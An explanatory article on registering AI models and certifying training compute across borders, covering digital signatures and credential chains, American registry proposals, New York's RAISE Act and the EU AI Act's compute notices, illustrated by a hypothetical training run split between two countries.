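# Registering AI models and certifying compute use across jurisdictions

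## How a record made in one country can be trusted in another

Registering AI models means recording, with a government or some other body, which models exist, who developed them and how much computing power went into them. Certifying compute use is narrower, and means that somebody vouches for how much computation a developer or data centre carried out. "Compute" is short for computing power. A model's training compute is usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Developers of the largest models perform these operations on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which they own or rent from a cloud provider, a company that sells time on its machines.

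Governments look to compute because it is easier to count than the other ingredients of AI. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, points out that the most advanced models need enormous amounts of compute, that large data centres are hard to hide, and that chips can't be copied the way data or algorithms can. Supply is also concentrated, with one manufacturer, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

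A government can demand records from companies on its own territory but not from a data centre abroad, even though finished models and rented computing time cross borders easily. An official who wants to act on a foreign record therefore has to decide whether to believe it. Some tools that could help are already in place, including registers required by law and the digital certificates used across the web, but much of what one state would need to check another's computations has only been proposed.

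### A training run split between two countries

A hypothetical developer trains one model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It performs 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP at a provider in country A and 0.6 × 10^26 at a provider in country B, then sells the model in country C. The example is invented, but American law does use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold.

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, counting only operations that advance the training. This is lower than the manufacturer's rated maximum because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. The length of the run is then the total compute divided by the product of the number of chips and the speed of each.

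| | Country A | Country B | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 0.9 × 10^26 | 0.6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Chips | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Useful FLOP per second, all chips | 1.2 × 10^19 | 0.8 × 10^19 | 2.0 × 10^19 |
| Duration | 7.5 million seconds, about 87 days | about 87 days | about 87 days |

Neither provider sees a run above 10^26. Each could truthfully state that its customer stayed below the threshold on its machines, even though the model on sale in C took 1.5 times the threshold in compute.

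How much efficiency a developer would lose by splitting a run this way depends partly on engineering, because the two sites have to keep exchanging model updates over a long-distance link. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, assumes that developers will manage it with little loss. The study calls this assumption pessimistic and adopts it so that its schemes still work if it comes true, so it is not evidence that split runs are common. Renting compute abroad is simpler. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction to get around checks that depend on the location of hardware or on tracing its shipment.

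### What a credential can vouch for

Before the model goes on sale, C's regulator asks for proof of how the developer made it. The regulator receives a credential, which is a statement that others can check, made by an issuer about a developer, model, chip or computation. The term covers quite different kinds of statements.

A credential may certify only that a developer or model is listed in a registry, which is a maintained list, public or confidential, of developers, models or chips. This is the easiest kind of credential to get right, because the body that keeps the registry makes the statement true by making the entry. C may learn little more than that somebody in A knows about the model.

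A statement of how much compute a computation used is a measurement, so it is subject to measurement error. It also matters whether the figure is a minimum or a maximum, because a maximum is harder to prove. The provider in A can show from its own records that the developer used at least 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP. To show that the developer used no more than that on the whole model, someone would have to establish that it didn't also rent machines for the work at any other data centre. Harack and colleagues list this asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims among the challenges of verifying AI agreements.

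Credentials can also be used to certify that a developer met a rule, but their reliability depends heavily on what the rule requires. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks that outsiders can verify, today or in the near future, whether a developer followed a protocol for safety evaluations. It is far less optimistic about verifying the inner workings of models, and even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. A certificate that certain tests took place is therefore more reliable than a certificate that a model is safe.

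### Issuer, holder and verifier

The names for the parties come from work on digital credentials at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2025) explains them with a university degree. The university is the issuer, the graduate who keeps the degree and shows it to others is the holder, and an employer who checks it before hiring is the verifier. By May 2025 the W3C had adopted all but two of the Verifiable Credentials specifications as web standards. They are general-purpose formats, designed for things like degrees and driving licences.

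In AI, the issuer is the body or device that makes the statement and is responsible for it. The holder is the developer, provider or operator that the credential concerns and that presents it. The verifier, such as a regulator, customs office or buyer, checks the credential and acts on it. In the split run, the provider in A issues a statement about 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, the developer holds it, and C's regulator verifies it. An organisation's role can change from one credential to another. When the same provider shows C a licence from A's government, the provider is the holder. A developer that signs a statement about its own training run is both issuer and holder, so C has only the developer's word that the statement is true.

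Because the holder carries the credential, C does not need access to A's registry. This is useful when the registry is confidential. A's government could keep its list of large training runs secret and still give each developer a signed copy of its own entry to show abroad.

### How a signature exposes a forgery

A developer that carries its own paperwork could edit it, but a digital signature makes such an edit detectable. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the procedure. The signer has two related large numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. To sign a text, it runs the text through a hash function, which condenses text of any length into a short string called a digest. For practical purposes, different texts give different digests. The signer then combines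 the digest with the private key to produce the signature. The verifier recomputes the digest from the text it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches that digest.

RSA, one of the three methods that the standard approves, shows how a public key can check something that only a private key can make. The public key is a pair of numbers (n, e) and the private key a pair (n, d). Leaving aside the padding that real systems add, the signer of a digest h computes

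s = h^d mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The verifier computes s^e mod n and checks that the result is h. With the toy values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the digest 4 gets the signature 4^7 mod 33 = 16. The verifier works out 16^3 mod 33 = 4, and the signature passes. Now let the developer change "0.9" to "0.5" in the provider's statement, so that the digest becomes 5. The old signature still gives 4, and the check fails. To make a new signature the developer would need d. Anybody can work out d here, because 33 is obviously 3 × 11, but in real use n has hundreds of digits and nobody knows a practical way to factor it with existing computers.

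NIST does not expect the signature methods in its 2023 standard to withstand attacks by a large quantum computer. In August 2024, according to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page, the US Secretary of Commerce approved two further signature standards designed to resist such attacks. These newer standards are relevant to any credential that states would want to rely on decades later.

### Where the checking stops

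A digital signature can be traced mathematically to a key, but not to the person or company that holds it. NIST points out that anyone with a key pair can sign a message and claim that the President of the United States signed it. C therefore has to know that the public key it is using belongs to the provider in A. The usual tool is a digital certificate, which binds a name to a public key and is signed by an organisation called a certificate authority.

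The verifier must then check the authority's own key. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper 2008), the internet's technical specification for such certificates, describes the standard answer, a chain of certificates. A verifier starts with a small number of keys it already holds, uses one of them to check an authority's certificate, uses that authority's key to check the next certificate, and continues until it reaches the key it needs.

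Trust starts with a trust anchor, the public key or institution that a verifier accepts without further proof and from which it derives other trust. One definition in the *trust anchor* entry of NIST's online glossary describes a key that someone built directly into hardware or software, or delivered securely by a separate channel. Between governments, that channel could be one official handing a key to another. Cryptography can't determine whose key to trust, so someone in C has to decide which one to install. That decision is political when the key belongs to a foreign government.

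### Expiry and revocation

A certificate's expiry date is part of the signed text, so a holder cannot extend it by editing the file. Sometimes an authority has to withdraw a credential before it expires, for instance because a thief has obtained a private key. This is called revocation, and verifiers must be able to learn of it. Informing them is the difficult part, because the holder still has the file and may want to keep presenting it.

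Cooper describes a method in which the authority regularly publishes a signed, time-stamped list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates, and the verifier checks the latest list for the certificate's number. If the authority publishes weekly, a verifier may accept a revoked certificate for up to a week. Online queries shorten the delay but require the verifier to trust the service that answers, whereas a signed list can safely pass through untrusted servers. Bernstein and colleagues describe a more compact W3C format, which records the status of credentials in a string of bits and allows for temporary suspension as well as revocation.

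Revoking a compute statement is less useful than revoking a key. If the provider in A finds half a year later that it undercounted the compute, it can withdraw its statement and issue a corrected one. By then the developer has trained the model and is selling it in C, and C's own law determines whether C can act.

### Valid and still false

A credential can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024), a draft of the W3C's core specification, uses "verification" only for establishing that a statement is authentic and current, and says explicitly that this does not imply the statement is true. The verifier then decides, under its own rules, whether to rely on this issuer for this kind of claim. The draft calls this step "validation" and leaves it outside the specification.

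A signature is still valid if the provider in A misreads its logs or signs a figure that is too low as a favour to a large customer. It is also valid if a thief made it with the provider's private key, so a signature system depends on keeping those keys secret. C's confidence in the figure of 0.9 × 10^26 therefore has to come from what it knows about the provider, especially how the provider counts compute and what it stands to lose by lying. C usually knows less about both when the provider is in another country.

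### Three ways trust crosses a border

One solution is a common authority that all the countries trust and whose key each of them installs as a trust anchor. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sketches something close to this. A developer would notify its host government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and providers would check the notification before granting access to large-scale compute. In the split run, an international body could add the 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP to the 0.6 × 10^26, which nobody does now, but only if both figures reach it. The board would start with large training runs alone, and a provider with 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP on its machines might not realise that it is hosting part of one. If notifications go to host governments instead, the provider in B may have to check a notice filed in another country, which is the original problem. The board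 considers the approach technically feasible and leaves the politics for others to assess. The politics look hard because states would have to agree on who runs the body, and a stolen key there would cast doubt on credentials in every member country at once.

Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one jurisdiction accepts credentials issued in another without repeating the assessment. Each country keeps its own issuer. Technically, this requires little more than what Cooper calls a cross-certificate, in which one certificate authority signs another's key. Verifiers in country C can then start from C's own authority, which they already trust, and reach country A's authority through one extra link.

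The legal side takes more work. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2023) published a model law on the cross-border recognition of identity management and trust services, which include electronic signatures. States can enact a model law as their own, and UNCITRAL stresses in the preamble to this one that mutual trust needs a legal foundation. In a comment on UNCITRAL's draft, the banking association BAFT named technically incompatible systems and legal barriers to recognition as obstacles. On the legal barriers, UNCITRAL had earlier observed that national laws conflict less when they require signature methods to be reliable without prescribing a particular technology.

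All of that concerns whether the provider in A really signed. To recognize compute credentials, C would also have to accept A's method of counting FLOP and trust A to check the count carefully. Developers would have a reason to get their certificates from whichever member checks least carefully. In the split run, C would hold two acceptable certificates, each below the threshold, until someone noticed that they concern the same model.

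C may prefer evidence it can check itself. Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral techniques, such as satellite imagery and intelligence work, from cooperative ones, in which a "Prover" tries to demonstrate its compliance to a "Verifier". Unilateral techniques can reveal roughly what data centres and power supply a country has, but not reliable detail about what the machines compute. C needs the other side's cooperation to learn that. The other side might admit inspectors, or run agreed computations in a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. It might also supply attestations, which are signed statements, usually made by hardware, about a machine's state or the work it did.

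Secrecy makes this kind of cooperation difficult, because data that prove compliance may also reveal commercial or military information. Experts disagree sharply about whether hardware can solve this problem. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Harack and colleagues are closer to the optimists. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, C would need a trust anchor, because it can rely on a chip's signature only if it accepts the key behind it, and that key will normally trace back to the chip's manufacturer. For the split run, C would also still need records from both sites and some assurance that no third site was involved.

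### Questions to put to any scheme

These routes can be combined, and a scheme that is strong on one point may be weak on another. The same questions therefore apply to a statute, a deployed system and a proposal alike:

- Who issues the credential and answers for it?
- What exactly does it vouch for: registration, a quantity of compute, or compliance with a rule?
- What is the trust anchor, and on whose word does the statement finally rest?
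- How can an authority in another country check it, and does it need the issuer's help to do so?
- Who can withdraw it, and how soon would a verifier abroad find out?
- How does it fail, whether through error, fraud, a stolen key or a training run split between A and B?

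## American model registries, from proposal to New York's law

In early 2023, the American government knew only what developers chose to tell it about the largest AI models. That July, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments should begin by finding out who was building such models. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that published the piece, and Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publishing company.

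Under the proposal, anyone developing a model slightly more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would have to tell a secure government office about its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The developer would keep the model and the data files. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful. A developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information would at least lose its registration.

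Hadfield and her co-authors wanted the filings kept confidential to protect trade secrets, and they did not want registration to bring other duties with it. The registrar would still have considerable power, because de-registration would make it illegal for any customer to keep using the model, roughly as if a business had lost its licence. The registrar could strike off a developer for poor disclosure but, unlike a licensing authority, could not refuse to register a model because it was dangerous.

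The proposal is also meant to separate scrupulous developers from the rest, since a developer that avoids such a light duty may deserve a closer look. That only works if the government has another way to find out who hasn't registered.

### What a developer would file

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, turned the idea into a detailed design, with Hadfield among the authors and Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of four conditions:

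- It took at least 10^26 FLOP to train.
- Its training data came to at least 10^14 tokens, the words or fragments of words that a language model processes.
- It uses at least 10^12 parameters while running. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and some models use only a fraction of theirs at a time.
- It took at least 10^23 FLOP and either learned mainly from data in a high-risk field, such as biological sequences or cyberattacks, or has shown that it makes dangerous work in such a field easier.

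McKernon and colleagues offered these figures as examples, chosen to leave out every model deployed before January 2024, and expected governments to keep revising them. The filing would cover the following.

| Subject | What the developer files |
|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name, company number, address, emergency contact, names of the model and its versions |
| Status | Date of release, and whether the model is on the market or recalled |
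| Openness | Licence, and whether users can obtain the model's parameters, training data or source code |
| Size | Total parameters, to within 10%, and the average number active in use |
| Compute | FLOP for training and all later retraining and fine-tuning, to within 10% of "an independent assessment" |
| Data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types of data, but not their sources |
| Design | A general description, too coarse for a rival to copy |
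| Hardware | Total capacity of the machines that train and run the model, and any cloud provider that hosts it |
| Safety and security | Protective measures, evaluations already carried out and their results, monitoring after release |

The compute entry presupposes an independent assessment, but the design does not name anyone to make it. An official could do some checking from the filing alone. A common rule of thumb, for models that use all their parameters at once, is

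C ≈ 6ND,

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. Suppose the developer of the split run filed N = 5 × 10^11 and D = 5 × 10^13. The official would expect about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a reported figure of 0.9 × 10^26 would look wrong. But all three numbers come from the developer, which could report 3 × 10^13 tokens instead and make the lower figure fit.

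The hardware entry is of limited help. The developer would name the cloud provider that hosts the finished model, which may not be either of the providers used to train it. The developer would also report the capacity of its machines but not the length of the training run, and total compute depends on both. McKernon and colleagues deliberately asked for little hardware detail, because a list of data-centre locations could help saboteurs and spies. The names of training providers would be much less sensitive than addresses, and with them C's regulator would at least know whom to ask in A and B.

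The 10% tolerance lets a developer whose model is slightly above the threshold report a figure below it. For example, 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could be reported as 0.99 × 10^26.

### When registration happens, and how often

Developers would register a model before giving the public access to it. McKernon and colleagues considered requiring registration earlier, as American law does for new drugs before clinical trials. They decided against it because early figures would be less reliable and many models are never released. They conceded that a model can do harm before release, for example if its developer loses control of it during testing.

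That concession matters more now than it did in 2024. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks involving its models and agents, including a July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A registry that begins at deployment would have no entry for a model that caused harm during testing.

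Under McKernon and colleagues' proposal, developers would confirm or correct their registry entries twice a year. They thought quarterly reports, which the US Commerce Department had proposed in September 2024, would put laboratories under constant pressure for little extra information, and that yearly updates would leave entries out of date.

To reduce paperwork further, a developer could register similar models as one family. A new version would need a full filing only if it exceeded the family's previous maximum by about 20% in parameters, compute or data. If the model from the split run had a successor with 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, an increase of 13%, the developer could usually just report its name. The same study notes that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal with little compute, so it adds a test based on dangerous capabilities. It also notes that reliable evaluations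 of such capabilities did not yet exist.

### Buyers as enforcers

The registry's administrators would give each model a unique identifier and each developer a digital certificate, patterned on the certificates browsers use to confirm a website's identity. The public could look up only whether a model was registered.

These tools support a duty on users. A business using a model above the thresholds would have to verify that the model was registered or face a fine in proportion to its use and, for large companies, its turnover. McKernon and colleagues argue that this would decentralise enforcement, because an unregistered developer would lose sales even if no inspector found it. They compare the duty to those on banks to check who their customers are, and on American pharmacies to check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner. The pressure would come from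 firms such as phone makers and search engines, which would write guarantees of registration into their contracts. They don't expect governments to prosecute individuals.

The argument is good for missing entries, and strongest when the developer is abroad. C has little power over a foreign developer, but it can fine a company in C that builds an unregistered model into its products. The duty does not address false entries, however. If the developer of the split run registered its model at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 1.5 × 10^26, every customer would find the model on the list and buy it without suspecting a problem. The compute figure would be confidential, and customers couldn't verify it even if they saw it.

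Even a missing entry is harder to interpret than the comparison with pharmacies suggests. The duty to register covers only models above the thresholds, so a buyer who finds no entry has to work out whether the model is exempt or illegal. That depends on compute, data and active parameters, which the developer knows but the buyer doesn't. McKernon and colleagues would have the developer assure its customers that the model is exempt, so buyers would still be relying on the developer's word. A signed public declaration of exemption would be no more reliable, but the government could punish the developer if it were false.

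The certificate can show that a named model is registered, but a customer who uses a model over the internet can't tell whether it is the named one.

McKernon and colleagues also want a government agency to run the registry with minimal outsourcing. They accept that outside organisations often work faster and more cheaply, but cite two failures. Reliance on private credit ratings contributed to the 2008 mortgage crisis, and investigators found shortcomings in Boeing's certification with the American aviation regulator, which lets manufacturers certify parts of their own work. In both cases, a private body judged quality under commercial pressure. Keeping a list of filings takes far less judgement, so these examples are stronger evidence against private assessors of compute or safety than against a private registrar.

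McKernon and colleagues also argue, more persuasively, that officials who run a registry learn how the industry works, and that the people writing AI policy can draw on that knowledge. But a registry also means the government holds secrets worth stealing. McKernon and colleagues themselves mention the 2015 breach at the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records.

Each country would have its own registry, and one country's registration might eventually satisfy another's reporting rules. The design only outlines this mutual recognition and does not specify how the second country would check the first country's entries, or what it would do if it doubted them.

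### New York registers companies

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to notify the federal government of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The register that became law is New York's, although McKernon and colleagues had doubted that their scheme could be enforced below the national level.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and expects companies to register by the law's effective date, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, runs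 the scheme.

The register rests on section 1428 of the General Business Law, which appears in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A "large frontier developer" may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement has to contain:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
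- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York;
- its owners, which for a private company means everyone with a stake of 5% or more now or in the previous five years, and for a listed company only holders of 50% or more;
- three contacts, the first of whom answers inquiries from government.

The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. DIGIT publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. Developers share the cost of running the scheme.

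An entry shows that a company told New York who it is and who owns it. None of the listed items is a model name, an amount of compute or a safety test result. The developer supplies all of this information, and section 1428 does not require the office to verify a statement before adding the company to the list. A regulator in C can look up the published list without New York's help, but the section does not provide for a signed certificate that the developer could present abroad.

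Elsewhere, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model on their own websites by the time they release it. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The required contents do not include compute either, and developers may redact trade secrets.

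Large developers must also write and publish their own framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, and the state can penalise them for breaking it. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review these frameworks, Infobae reports, but a company's place on the list doesn't depend on the outcome.

DIGIT may be able to add training compute to what developers must file without a new law. Section 1428 requires developers to file "all the information required by the office", and the Act lets DIGIT consider further reporting requirements by regulation.

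New York's register applies earlier than the 2024 design in one respect, because it covers companies that develop or operate a frontier model even before its release. Large developers must also send DIGIT summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of such models. The summaries are confidential, but DIGIT may pass them to "other governmental entities". The Act doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether a foreign regulator could receive one.

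### What it costs to stay off the list

A developer that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, can face a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A large frontier developer has, by definition, more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a full year of penalties, $365,000, would be less than 0.1% of its revenue. McKernon and colleagues had wanted penalties that grow with revenue, because a fixed sum large enough to ruin a small laboratory would have little effect on a large one.

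The state's Attorney General may have a stronger remedy. If a large developer fails to publish or transmit a document that the Act requires, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A disclosure statement looks like such a document, though a court would have to agree. A state spokeswoman gave no details of how New York would pursue companies that don't register, according to Infobae, but National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

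The Act has no counterpart to de-registration. A statement can go out of date, but section 1428 does not expressly allow DIGIT to remove a company from the list because its models proved dangerous, or require DIGIT to alert regulators elsewhere when an entry lapses.

Buyers also have no clear duty to check the list. One sentence in section 1428 penalises "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure on file, but it probably applies only to large frontier developers, because the prohibition it enforces is limited to them. The Act never defines "large frontier model", and the sentence read alone might also cover a bank running someone else's model. Under the narrower reading, New York lacks the market pressure on which the 2024 design relied.

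### Who counts to 10^26

Everything above depends on a compute total that the developer calculates itself. The New York State Senate's text defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because both types of operation count, a developer can't avoid the definition by switching from one to the other. The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, and a company can qualify as soon as it begins a run intending to use that much compute.

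The Act doesn't prescribe a method of counting compute, require developers to file the result, or assign any office or auditor to check it. National Law Review advises companies to write an internal memorandum on whether the law covers them and to include their "computing assumptions". The evidence will therefore be in the developer's own files, and the state would normally see it only after becoming suspicious.

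Suppose the developer of the split run offers its model in New York. The Act's definition of a frontier model covers all the compute used to train it, wherever the machines are, so the model qualifies with a total of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, even though the developer used two providers. But the Act does not require the providers in A and B to report merely for supplying the compute. If the developer counted only the 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP from A, it would conclude it had nothing to file, and DIGIT would have no record showing otherwise.

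An honest developer with revenue of $600 million would appear on New York's list. C's regulator could find its name there but would learn nothing about the two sites. If the developer's revenue were $400 million, it would not be on the list, though it would still have to publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents.

The definition is harder to apply when one company trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP in A and a second company trains it further with 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP in B. The Act appears to count both amounts towards the second company's model, because the total includes the original run. The second company can calculate that total only if the first discloses its figure, which doesn't have to appear in any of the documents the Act requires companies to publish.

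### Other states and federal law

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's law. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares the three laws. California requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, while New York allows 72 hours for reporting. Illinois has similar requirements and also requires independent audits of compliance. The comparison mentions a register of developers only for New York.

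The Illinois audit could be more useful to a foreign regulator than New York's list, because someone other than the developer will have examined its conduct. How much more useful depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on whether the audit covers compute. If only developers above the threshold must hire an auditor, the audit would not catch a developer that has wrongly placed itself below it.

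A filing in one of these states does not replace a filing in New York. The RAISE Act's duties apply in addition to those under other laws, and the act has no procedure for accepting another state's documents. The Paypers expects large developers to face overlapping requirements from the start of 2027. Mondaq notes that separate state standards are in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law.

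DIGIT may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements for reporting incidents are substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. It must still send DIGIT a copy of each report at the same time as it reports to the federal authorities, and breaking the federal rule also violates New York law. If the federal rule stops meeting the conditions, DIGIT must revoke the designation.

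The arrangement covers only incident reports, so a federal register of developers, if Congress created one, would not by itself release anyone from filing under section 1428. Still, the arrangement is the most developed recognition provision in the Act, and its steps would suit an agreement between countries quite well: a test of equivalence, a declaration by the company, copies to both authorities, and a duty to withdraw recognition when the other side's rules weaken. It compares rules but has no step for checking whether the other authority enforces them.

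### Many registries behind one national register

Blycha and colleagues disagree with the 2024 design about who should keep the records. Their proposal covers AI agents, which pursue a goal without a person approving each action. Each agent would have an entry tied to the person or company legally responsible for it. A government could run the register itself, or set standards and accredit others to keep the records. In the second case, accredited registries, platforms and marketplaces would publish to one national register through a shared open protocol, and the state wouldn't have to build or fund the system.

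The registry would have to be independent of every company that operates or deploys agents, so that the government need not rely on a vendor's statements about its own products. This answers part of the objection to outsourcing, but registries that compete for customers would still face commercial pressure, since customers may prefer the registry that asks the fewest questions. Accreditation would have to prevent registries from relaxing their checks to win customers, and somebody in government would need enough expertise to judge them.

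Governments would also rely on the protocol's steward for specifications, testing and certification. The current steward is the protocol's developer, a company called Nooriam. Blycha and colleagues suggest that an independent standards body could take over as adoption grows. Until then, a government could replace its registry software but would still depend on one private company for the rules the software follows.

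Under the proposal's version of the duty on users, software supervising a company's agents would refuse to relay messages to any outside agent that couldn't present a valid registration. The check would happen at every interaction, so it wouldn't depend on a purchasing department remembering to make it. Requiring a registry entry for every agent in a regulated activity would also resolve the question about exempt models. However, the refusal only works where operators run the supervising software, and Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the registered share of agents falls as long as companies keep deploying unregistered ones.

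Across borders, each agent's identity would rest on a national digital identity scheme. Singapore, for example, might recognize an agent registered under Australia's scheme through existing channels between the two governments. The proposal lists empirical validation among its open questions. It also doesn't address the problem of the split run. Many agents can run on the same model, and C's regulator could learn from an entry who is responsible for one of them, but not how much compute went into the model.

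## The European Union's notifications, database and certificates

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and creates three kinds of official record. Developers must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of any general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Companies that sell AI for sensitive purposes, such as managing workers, must enter their products in an EU database. A few of those products also need a certificate from an independent assessor, and every member state must accept that certificate.

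The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It did not change the notice but postponed most of the rules behind the database and the certificates.

The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a finished product built on one or more models. It calls the company that puts either on the market the "provider". This is normally the developer, and the term does not refer to cloud providers in the usual sense of companies that rent out machines.

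| | Notice | Database entry | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | General-purpose model | High-risk system | High-risk system, in a few categories |
| Issuer | Developer | Developer, or a public body that uses the system | Notified body, an assessor designated by a member state |
| Covers training compute | Yes | No | No |
| Position in late 2026 | In force and enforceable | Prototype only | Designation rules in force, main requirements postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

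### Notice of a large model

Under *Article 51* of the Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning roughly that it matches the most advanced models. The law presumes this once training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of New York's threshold, though the Commission may change the EU threshold as technology develops. Training a model with that much compute cost tens of millions of euros in 2024, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

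*Article 52*, in the European Commission's official text as amended, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer of the split run passes 10^25 after 500,000 seconds, or about six days, at the combined speed of its two sites. But a company that rents 50,000 chips for three months knows much earlier that it will pass the threshold, so its two weeks would probably begin before training does. The 2024 American design would not have required notice until the model's release.

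The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. For the split run, records from either site alone would be enough. A developer whose model is below the threshold files nothing, and the Act provides no certificate that the model stayed below it.

A developer can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria that go beyond compute. The developer of a designated model can request a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons, and must wait another six months if the request fails. Article 52 allows these requests only for designated models, so it is less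 clear how a developer could later get a compute-based classification removed.

Classification puts a model on file and requires its developer to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. The list would identify models, whereas New York's register identifies companies. It isn't clear whether the Commission had published the list by late 2026. Its statement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a list of more than 180 organisations that signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, but does not mention a list of models.

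### How developers estimate compute

The Commission issued guidelines in July 2025, two weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported. The guidelines count the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, and accept two main methods of estimating it.

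One method starts from the hardware:

C = N × T × P × U,

where N is the number of chips, T the length of the run in seconds, P the peak speed of each chip and U the average share of that speed that the run achieves. Suppose the chips in the split run have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieve 40% of it. The site in A then contributes 30,000 × 7.5 million × 10^15 × 0.4 = 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer works out B's share in the same way and adds it.

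The other method uses the model's design to count the operations that training requires. For the most common type of language model, it simplifies to the 6ND rule that an official could use to check an American filing. A developer that can apply both methods should get similar answers, and a large gap would suggest a mistake or missing data.

The guidelines accept an estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. That margin is generous, but U is hard to estimate precisely across a run that lasts months. The margin makes no difference to a model at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but it matters near the threshold. A developer whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could estimate 0.95 × 10^25 in good faith and not notify anybody.

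### When one company modifies another's model

Many companies adapt models that others trained, and it would make little sense to treat them all as developers of new models. The guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of a new model, with the duties that follow, only if its modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose one company trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP in A, and a second company trains it further in B. The threshold at which the second company must itself notify the Commission is 0.3 × 10^26 FLOP. It would have to notify if it used 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP but not if it used 0.2 × 10^26, even though that is twice the amount that triggers notification for a model trained from scratch.

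If the original developer keeps its compute secret, the second company can't calculate a third of it. For a model with systemic risk, the guidelines then set the threshold at one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The second company's 0.2 × 10^26 FLOP is well over that. The same modification can therefore fall inside or outside the rule depending on whether the modifier knows or can estimate the original model's compute. A modifier near the threshold has a reason to ask for the figure, but the original developer has no obvious reason to share it.

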